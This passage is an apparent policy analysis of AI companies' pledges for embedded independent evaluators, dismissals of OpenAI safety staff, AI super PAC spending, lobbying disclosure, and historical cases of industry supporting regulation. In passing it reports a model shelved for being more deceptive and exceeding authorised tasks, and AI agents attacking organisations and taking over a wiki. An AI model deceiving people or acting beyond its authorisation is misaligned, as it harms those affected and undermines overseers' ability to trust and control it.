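OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

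The critics object to the difference between the pilot and the pledge more than to the choice of assessors. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed about six weeks earlier, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but agreed that it had not met Altman's commitment. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

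The critics are right on the narrow question. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to play down its own project, says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with a short trial, but OpenAI could have given that reason in September, when Altman promised much more.

The pilot is still decent evidence that OpenAI wants some outside assessment. The company has accepted critical reports about its models, and the assessors can tell the public when it refuses a request. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027. If that happens after public attention has moved on, it will be stronger evidence of OpenAI's commitment than the pledge was.

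### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. This is much closer to the original pledge than OpenAI's pilot is.

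The scope is also broad. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will assess risks and publish the results. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. SecureBio is another evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement, so evaluators could in principle follow a problem from one model to the next.

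Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, so it keeps some control over publication. It is also less clear who would settle a dispute about access or redactions than it is in Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI. Anthropic and METR may have agreed on a good procedure, but Transluce's published terms make it easier to judge what OpenAI can block.

Payment and conflicts of interest are the weakest part of Anthropic's record. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), while saying pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small audit firm would. But it earns money helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives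 it some reason to avoid finding the technology dangerous.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This expectation is not a binding commitment, and some of the money would presumably buy testing that Anthropic needs anyway. Still, $1 billion is a large sum for a company that only wants good publicity.

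The best early evidence about Anthropic came on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. It is unclear how much the assessment relied on the new access. But Anthropic had recently filed to sell shares to the public, so this was an awkward time to let outsiders publish something alarming about the company.

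On the evidence so far, Anthropic has kept more of its promise than OpenAI, and did so sooner. It had a head start, because it had already run a trial with METR in March and worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other large developers have offered much less. Charnock and colleagues say Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessments. The open letter lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among the leaders who had called for them. None of the three companies appears to have named an embedded evaluator or published terms of access by early December. Meta does not appear to have made even a general pledge.

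Google DeepMind's safety framework mentions external evaluations "as appropriate", so outsiders may already test some of its models, but that is different from placing an evaluator inside the company. As in Illinois, the other companies' silence makes the conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI more informative.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Balesni had worked on alignment and on keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it.

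*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the people it fired of violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Press reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisation.

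The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs:

- Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies during an investigation for which the company was still writing the rules.
- Balesni said he had been working on an agreement between companies with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
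- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because the IT department had not removed her access, and had reported it within minutes.

They also denied leaking information to a news outlet about a supposed new model architecture that would be harder to monitor.

The public evidence is not enough to settle this dispute. Companies need to protect technical secrets, and a researcher can break a rule while acting in good faith. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, said he had no firm opinion because he did not know what had been shared or with whom. He also said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations. California protects employees who report problems to the government or within their own company.

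The three asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for abandoning third-party audits. They also asked it to keep Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access, and to tell staff clearly how they could work with outside organisations. The request for clear guidance is sensible whichever account is true. If employees can't tell which conversations might get them fired, they will say less to evaluators, who will then miss problems that don't appear in documents.

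The restrictions OpenAI announced in November make the rules clearer, since an approved employee knows the company has permitted the conversation. But the employees with the most troubling information may be the ones the company has not approved. OpenAI may have introduced the restrictions in response to a real leak or to gain tighter control over what outsiders learn, and either motive would have produced similar rules.

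### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI also cost itself money in September by cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters (2026) reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

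Shelving a model means giving up revenue and letting competitors catch up, so OpenAI's decision to do so is stronger evidence of concern about safety than any of its endorsements. But a company with purely commercial motives might have done the same. OpenAI's agents had already attacked other organisations, and the company warned more than 100 of them about such activity that same week. Another incident with a less reliable model could have been extremely expensive. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

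The decision is weak evidence of OpenAI's attitude to audits, because its own staff ran the tests, applied the company's standards and decided what to do. A company can be sincerely worried about its models and still prefer to judge them itself. An executive who has just watched the internal process stop a bad release might well conclude that outside auditors are unnecessary.

OpenAI cancelled a major release over alignment tests, which makes it less plausible that the company had no intention of letting safety findings affect its business. An auditor's report is more likely to lead to changes at a company that has already acted on bad test results.

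### The White House Accord

At the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. One of the accord's four commitments is to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

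This commitment is far weaker than the pledges of 12 September. A company could probably meet it by hiring one firm to run a narrow test, and would not be fined for breaking it, because the obligation is only moral. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal (Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*) and asked who would audit the auditors. Her question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and she would benefit from stricter requirements.

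The accord was easier to fulfil than Altman's pledge, and it may already have lowered expectations. Mowshowitz points out that in November OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge. The pilot fell short of the pledge, but he found it plausible that it met the accord's terms.

Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, argue that under such a regime a company shares only what it wants to. They note that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after Brockman signed. They also cite incidents that OpenAI disclosed only after outsiders had found them, including its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but they treat the dismissals as further proof when the facts of the dismissals remain in dispute.

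Supporters of a voluntary approach can reply that nobody yet knows how to do this work well. Even Anthropic says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A legislature that set the details now might get them wrong. A year of pilots could show, for instance, whether six weeks is long enough to learn anything useful, or whether evaluators need access to internal messages.

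But the pilots also weaken the trade associations' objection that AI auditing hardly exists as a profession. The objection will be harder to make if METR can work inside Anthropic without disaster and if Anthropic and Accenture spend what they expect to. A statute could also provide what the companies cannot easily create themselves, such as funding that does not come from the company being assessed, and it would apply to Meta and others that have promised little.

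A company that offered access mainly to avoid legislation would probably stop asking for legislation once the offer had worked, but Anthropic continued. By October, a federal bill it had drafted had leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law. The draft suggests that Anthropic still wanted binding rules after embracing voluntary ones. It also shows that Anthropic, like OpenAI, wanted those rules to come with broad preemption, which was not clear from its endorsements of state audit laws.

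### Making embedded access compulsory

A developer could make its pledge partly enforceable without any new law. The safety frameworks that auditors in Illinois will check must describe how each company uses outside assessors, but the current wording is too vague to test. OpenAI's framework promises independent evaluation "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's promise it "as appropriate". If a company replaced such a phrase with a commitment to permanent, employee-like access, an auditor could report a breach and the state could seek a fine. This change would burden a company that meant to keep its promise much less than one that did not.

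Some California legislators want to go further and station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 8 December 2026). The nearest federal equivalent, the FRONTIER Act's IVO assessment, would not put auditors on the premises.

It is not yet clear how the developers will respond. Their responses could be revealing because the proposal would require more of some than of others. Anthropic already has METR in its offices, so it would have to change relatively little unless the bill also took away its control over redactions or its choice of evaluator. OpenAI would probably have to provide more access than its pilot allows. If it backed the bill while the outcome was still open, and did not ask legislators to replace employee-like access with the terms of its pilot, that would considerably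 weaken critics' view that it is retreating from Altman's pledge.

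## Election spending, trade associations and lobbying

A developer can endorse an audit law while its executives, political committees or trade association oppose the people who write such laws. Federal filings from the 2026 midterm elections are good evidence on this because they record how much each super PAC spent on a race and which candidate it supported or opposed.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of it came from two networks. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger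 safeguards. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

### Companies, executives and investors

The largest known gifts connected to AI developers came from a mixture of companies and individuals:

| Donor | Who they are | Recipient | Amount |
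|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | OpenAI's president and his wife | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Founders of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Meta | Developer | Four super PACs | $65 million, of which it got $25 million back |
| Anthropic | Developer | Public First Action | $40 million, not for use in elections |
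| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Public First's super PAC | $1 million |

Headlines often blur these differences. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes super PAC spending to the two companies, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) refers to a gift that could not go to candidates. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) does not name OpenAI itself among the donors to Leading the Future. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either of the company's two $20 million gifts to influence an election. Amodei's personal donation has no such restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

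Anthropic's gifts can still increase campaign spending despite the restriction on them, because a group that uses them for public education can put more of its other donations into campaigns. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much money the gifts freed up for campaigns.

Brockman's donation is harder to interpret. He is OpenAI's president and signed the White House Accord on its behalf. In May and June 2026, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit bill and proposed mandatory federal audits, while a network he had helped fund was attacking a state legislator who had written a tougher safety law. But executives have political views of their own, and Brad Carson, who heads the opposing group Public First Action, told CNBC that OpenAI employees had donated to it.

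The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Around the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the remaining $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He complained that the matter had become "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, attributes the retreat to pressure from staff. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In their reported explanations, neither man said that Leading the Future had been wrong about regulation, so the withdrawal is better evidence of employees' influence than of a change in executives' beliefs.

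Meta's spending is easier to attribute because the company paid directly. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times, describes it as Meta's biggest election investment so far. The committees backed candidates from both parties, particularly in states considering AI legislation or a pause on building data centres. In July and August they refunded $25 million to Meta, which called this part of "adjustments" and did not explain further. That leaves $40 million, the same amount that Anthropic gave to Public First Action, but Meta's committees could spend theirs on candidates. The spending fits Meta's silence on the Illinois audit law, though nothing in the reporting connects it to audits.

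### Alex Bores and Micah Lasher

The networks fought hardest over New York's 12th Congressional District in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Candidates in the 23 June Democratic primary included Alex Bores, who had introduced the RAISE Act in the state Assembly, and Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored it. The primary was the second most expensive for a House seat on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

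| Spending | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Against Bores | Leading the Future | Just over $8 million |
| For Bores | Public First's network | About $13 million to $15 million |
| For Bores | All super PACs favouring AI safety, including Public First's | About $18 million to $19 million |
| For Lasher | A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | $10 million |

The estimates for Bores differ partly because they cover different groups. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million for both networks together, which implies about $13 million for Public First. The larger figure in City & State (2026) includes a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire.

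Lasher won with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Rogelberg reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

The defeat of Bores, Leading the Future's main target, does not show that the group's advertising worked, though it could count keeping him out of Congress as a victory. Lasher was the favourite, Nadler had chosen him as his successor, and he had Bloomberg's financial backing. Supporters of AI safety also spent more than twice as much on Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. The two campaigns may have cancelled each other out, or neither may have changed many votes. The attacks may have helped Bores, who became nationally known as Leading the Future's top target, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

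Nor did the district's voters reject AI regulation, because both leading candidates had sponsored the same law.

The race also provides little evidence of the industry's view of audits. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act as New York enacted it. CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a more aggressive version, before Hochul weakened the reporting requirements and the fines. Legislators had dropped the audit clause in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched, so the group never had to fight it.

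Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs also spend money to send a message to other politicians. On this view, Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would target them if they wrote an AI law without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know they would have support. Kovacevich's trade association opposed SB 53, but his explanation would account for the $8 million spent against a candidate who was likely to lose anyway. If the aim was to frighten state legislators, the spending had no obvious effect in California, where legislators passed three bills on audits about two months later.

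### What the networks won

By early July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries and two had not yet faced voters. Every candidate Public First Action had supported had won except Bores.

Super PACs' win rates are poor evidence of their influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how a super PAC can inflate its win rate by spending fairly small sums on many races that its preferred candidates are nearly certain to win. White's main example is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled its strategy. Fairshake advertised a win rate of about 92%, but its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

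The AI networks mostly avoided competitive races in November. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was in South Carolina, where it supported Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Counts of the AI money supporting her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

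Public First also had mixed results. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost his seat, and $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who won his primary but lost in November.

The losses are also poor evidence of voters' views on AI policy. Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), and many of the Republicans these groups backed would probably have lost anyway. Some of the advertising hardly touched on AI. One Leading the Future advertisement promoted a candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues. Voters in some places had strong feelings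 about data centres, but few were probably thinking about third-party audits.

### Two ways to read Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic's $40 million in gifts to Public First Action supports the view that it sincerely wants regulation. The gifts cost far more than a press release, and Anthropic chose to announce them when Public First Action would have kept them secret. Anthropic's advocacy also drew a well-funded opponent, Leading the Future, which Kovacevich argued was a direct response to the company's work on AI legislation.

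The policies that Anthropic promoted alongside its political spending also became stricter. In February Anthropic (2026) mainly wanted developers to be more transparent, and opposed preempting state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. By July it said that transparency was not enough. It wanted governments to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that followed unsafe practices, and be able to slow or block dangerous models. A power to block models would most affect the companies with the most capable ones, including Anthropic, so its position is hard to explain as a search for the mildest possible rule.

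A more sceptical reading is that Anthropic was spending money to get rules that suit it. It already publishes a safety framework and gives outside evaluators access, so a legal requirement would force larger changes on rivals such as Meta. Anthropic denies that the policies are meant to benefit it, and points out that they would increase scrutiny of companies like itself and exempt smaller developers. This does not address the effect on competitors of its own size.

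Some of the other policies would benefit Anthropic more directly. Public First Action campaigns for export controls on AI chips, and in its July announcement Anthropic also asked for action against "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's. Both policies would hold back Chinese developers whether or not American developers are audited. A company could support them out of concern for national security, but a purely commercial company would want them too. Anthropic did not divide the $40 million between these aims, so there is no way to tell how much of it supports independent evaluation.

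The gifts are therefore strong evidence that Anthropic wants regulation, but much weaker evidence of its motives. The best reason to think its support is sincere is that it asked for a power to block releases. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals could have asked only for audits it expected to pass.

### What lobbying disclosures leave out

Federal lobbying reports rarely show which side a company took on a bill, so it is hard to use them to check its public position. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report every quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they worked on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They do not have to say whether they supported a bill, opposed it or wanted to change it.

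Two developers could file identical lobbying reports even if they wanted different versions of a bill. Each might report spending $1 million in a quarter and list the FRONTIER Act, though one asked members of Congress to keep the emergency orders and the other asked them to delete the orders and keep only the clause on state laws. The totals are also hard to interpret because a company does not have to divide its spending by bill. The same $1 million might also cover lobbying on chip exports, copyright, electricity supply and defence contracts.

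A rising lobbying budget shows that a company has more at stake in Washington, but not what it wants. Federal reports also leave out lobbying of state legislatures, which have made most of the decisions about audits so far. A letter to a committee is usually much better evidence of a company's position, since it identifies a bill and states what the company wants.

Super PAC filings record which candidate the money supported or opposed, but the record of how the money moved can be incomplete. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

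### Speaking through a trade association

A company can stay silent on a bill, or even praise it, while its trade association opposes it. Meta, for example, spoke favourably of California's SB 53, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), to which Meta belongs, opposed the final text.

Outsiders cannot tell why the association's position differed from Meta's. Meta may have argued against that position and lost, been content for each to address a different audience, or cared too little to object. Minutes of the association's policy committees could settle the question, but associations do not normally publish them.

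CCIA continued to oppose state AI laws in 2026. It objected to Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a March hearing and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lamont signed the bill. The association also estimates that the federal government would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

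Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly supported some bills that trade associations opposed. Both endorsed Illinois's SB 315 over TechNet's objections, and OpenAI endorsed AB 1405, which TechNet, CCIA and two other associations had opposed. But a company can endorse a bill without criticising the association that opposes it, and legislators may then be unsure which of them speaks for the industry.

A developer could give stronger evidence of its commitment by resigning from an association that fights audits, or by telling legislators that the association does not speak for it. Resigning would mean losing help on unrelated matters such as tax and copyright, but a developer would give up much less by correcting the association publicly. A member that sincerely wants audits has little excuse for not doing so when its association tells a committee that audits are unworkable.

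The FRONTIER Act may soon test AI developers' support for audits. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. In July her office had quoted nine organisations praising the original bill, and CCIA was not among them. If CCIA opposes the revision, members that say they support audits will have to decide whether to contradict the association.

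### Research on companies' influence

Researchers have also looked at what companies tell federal agencies, which must invite public comments before they make most rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. Excluding very short comments and mass campaigns left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

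According to the theory of information capture, companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. A test of the theory found little support for it in the comments. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. About half of the businesses' comments cited the company's own work, but businesses did this no more often than other organisations did.

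Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations. This is a reason to treat an association's letters as part of its members' lobbying, even when the members' own statements are friendlier.

The study measures citations, but a company could persuade an official in a meeting without citing anything. The business category covers far more than frontier developers, and the data do not record whether a commenter wanted stricter or weaker rules. Tran and colleagues note that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

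For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its private interests. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy, and 10 named academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers that governments rely on.

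Interviews with 17 people can show how companies might gain influence, but not how often they succeed. The interviews also took place before any large developer had endorsed a compulsory audit. Still, agenda-setting describes much of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Each published a detailed plan for federal law and offered legislators a definition of a reasonable audit. A company can do this sincerely and still considerably influence how closely anyone examines it.

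## How other industries came to support their own regulation

Lobbying reports and campaign filings show what a company spent, but not what it privately wanted. Researchers who study older industries have sometimes had better evidence, such as the minutes of closed meetings. American employers, the tobacco company Philip Morris and the oil company ExxonMobil have all expressed support for laws that would regulate or tax them, and in each case someone later found evidence of their private motives.

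### Employers and Social Security

The Social Security Act of 1935 created national old-age insurance and pushed the states into providing unemployment insurance, with payroll taxes to pay for both. Most employers opposed the Act, although a few prominent executives supported it. By 1950 businesses offered little organised opposition even to expanding it.

Peter Swenson explains employers' support for the law mainly by the competitive advantage that large firms with pension plans stood to gain once the Depression had changed the labour market. In his account, reformers designed the law so that many employers would support it once it was in force, but employers did not dictate it.

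Swenson studied employers in Sweden before he joined the American debate. In *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange* (2019), he recalls that the Swedish Employers' Confederation opened its entire archives to him, including confidential minutes and a former chief executive's diaries. He found that Swedish employers had been content to let the labour movement introduce social insurance. This is unusually good evidence about Swedish employers, but American employers had different competitors and faced weaker unions, so it does not settle what American employers wanted.

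Hacker and Pierson argue that most of the American supporters were accommodating a law they expected to pass anyway. Their best evidence is a private talk that Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), gave to prominent employers in October 1934. Lund said the business leaders advising the Commerce Department almost unanimously thought they should oppose unemployment insurance. He added that they were nonetheless inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in", and asked his listeners not to repeat this.

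Hacker and Pierson also checked whether employers got the changes they asked for. Employer groups wanted more federal control of unemployment insurance, worker contributions to it, and an exemption for firms with their own pension plans. All three proposals failed, though the exemption passed the Senate. Edwin Witte, the law's chief architect, thought an unemployment insurance bill could probably get through Congress "whether a single employer is for it or not".

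These defeats show that employers were weak, but they are little help in judging whether employers were sincere, since a sincere supporter can also lose arguments over details. Lund's talk is better evidence of what employers wanted, but he led an association that opposed the bill, and he was describing other people's opinions.

Employers' later support for Social Security was mixed. In a 1939 survey by *Fortune* magazine, only 17.3% of executives wanted to repeal the programme, but only 24.3% wanted to keep it as it was. After the Second World War, the US Chamber of Commerce proposed extending benefits to all elderly people, but Hacker and Pierson show that the plan would also have eliminated the programme's reserve fund and was meant to contain the programme. Because the Chamber proposed it when the political climate seemed to be turning in its favour, they conclude that its earlier restraint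 had been partly strategic.

Some employers did become real supporters of Social Security. They could count federal benefits towards the pensions they had promised their workers, so an increase in those benefits saved them money. The law itself had changed what these firms wanted. A historian who saw only their support in the 1950s could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had wanted the law in 1935.

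### Medicare before and after the 1964 election

In November 1964, a Democratic landslide made it almost certain that Congress would pass some form of Medicare. Broockman studied this moment because the law's political prospects had changed without any sudden economic change that winter. If business groups' economic interests explained their positions on Medicare, those positions should have stayed much the same.

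They changed within months:

| Speaker | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Schlotterbeck, US Chamber of Commerce | The country does not need "social security medicine" (January 1964) | Some retired people have trouble paying for care, and higher cash benefits are the best answer (May 1965) |
| Leslie Dikovics, Council of State Chambers of Commerce | A substantial portion of the elderly already have cover (January 1964) | Elderly people who cannot reasonably pay should receive full medical care (May 1965) |
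| NAM | Businesses should urge every member of the House to oppose any such plan (September 1964) | Members should back a Republican alternative (late November 1964) |

NAM's records show why it changed its position. At a meeting on 24 November 1964, it told large companies that only two members of the House committee handling the Medicare bill could be relied on to oppose it. It recommended a plan by the committee's senior Republican, John Byrnes, because if Medicare was inevitable, members could at least argue for separate financing. Meanwhile, NAM kept urging its members to fight the administration's bill.

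A NAM official wrote to Byrnes that industry could strongly support his plan, and listed five of its advantages. Broockman points out that all five were over President Johnson's plan, not over having no programme. He compares the official to a patient who asks a dentist for a less painful root canal, since the request doesn't show that the patient wants one.

Broockman also compared what Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, told different audiences. Mills usually avoided mentioning Medicare to chambers of commerce but spoke about it readily to groups that Broockman classes as elderly. This part of the study is weaker, because the two examples in that category are a Kiwanis convention and a Lions Club. Kiwanis and Lions are general service clubs whose members often include local business owners.

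Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, replied that many large corporations had genuinely supported Medicare. He accused other scholars of inferring what businesses thought from the official positions of national associations. He considered NAM small, unrepresentative and far to the right of most large companies. He also argued that fear of a worse law could not explain the change of tone, because Congress was not considering a more radical bill.

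His 2019 rejoinder strengthens this second objection. Byrnes's plan covered drugs, outpatient care and nursing homes, whereas the administration's bill covered only hospital care. Byrnes's plan would have been an odd choice for business groups that just wanted the smallest programme available.

However, a company can judge a bill by more than its size. The letter to Byrnes praised his plan for being voluntary, keeping its money separate from Social Security and using private administrators. Byrnes privately conceded that his bill had no chance of passing. A group that wanted to divide Medicare's supporters could therefore praise a generous alternative without expecting it to become law.

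Swenson relied partly on a 1967 interview in which Byrnes recalled the view of big business, probably General Motors in particular. Broockman (2019), in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, notes that the words Byrnes remembered were very tentative: "Maybe we might come out better in the long run." He adds that General Motors might have played down its opposition so that Byrnes would concentrate on bills that threatened the company more.

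That is possible, but a researcher who argues this way can always think of a strategic reason for a friendly statement, and so could never find a sincere one. Broockman's comparison over time is more convincing because it could have shown the opposite.

He makes another such comparison. Swenson had cited a joint statement from 37 state manufacturers' associations, which asked for changes to the Medicare bill without objecting to its core. One signatory, the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, had opposed Medicare in any form in 1964, telling Congress it was "socialistic legislation."

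Broockman and Swenson disagreed even about what NAM's January 1965 survey of its members showed. Broockman first described it as showing nearly unanimous opposition to Medicare. Swenson pointed out that only 36% were recorded as against it, and that NAM did not say how many were in favour. He called the report ambiguous and thought NAM might have left out an inconvenient figure.

Broockman is more convincing on the national associations, which changed their position for tactical reasons. It is less clear what individual large companies wanted, and Swenson rightly warns against relying on associations to find out. Chapin agrees with Swenson that business is not a single group with fixed views. Relying on associations is less of a problem for AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic have stated their own positions on most of the important bills.

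### How tactical proposals became permanent programmes

Business groups and their allies supported alternatives to Medicare but did not get the result they wanted. According to Broockman, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, spent more than $900,000 promoting its own plan of state-run aid for the poor. The association attacked the administration's bill for covering too little. Byrnes made a similar criticism when he presented his voluntary insurance plan.

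On 2 March 1965, Mills surprised the committee by proposing to combine all three plans. The administration's hospital insurance became Medicare Part A, Byrnes's plan became Part B, and the AMA's became Medicaid. Byrnes had trouble arguing against it because it contained ideas he had recommended. An AMA official said he had never expected to "end up spending several million dollars in advertising to expand the bill".

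All three programmes still exist. Their history is strong evidence that an insincere proposal can produce a law that lasts and is much larger than its proposers intended. But this happened because Democrats already had the votes to pass their own bill, which let Mills add his opponents' ideas to it.

The outcome had been very different in 1960, when the AMA and business groups backed a modest programme of state-run medical aid, hoping to reduce demand for Medicare. Medicare's supporters did not have the votes for anything stronger, so only the modest programme became law. In all but a few states, it failed to provide care.

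Developers' support for AI audits could help or hinder stricter regulation. If legislators have the votes to require an adequacy assessment, they can combine it with the compliance audits a developer supports. Without those votes, they may get only the compliance audits, which the developer can then cite as a reason not to require more.

### Philip Morris and the Food and Drug Administration

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, fought the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the FDA that power. The company then spent most of the next decade asking Congress to give the FDA that power, on terms the company could accept.

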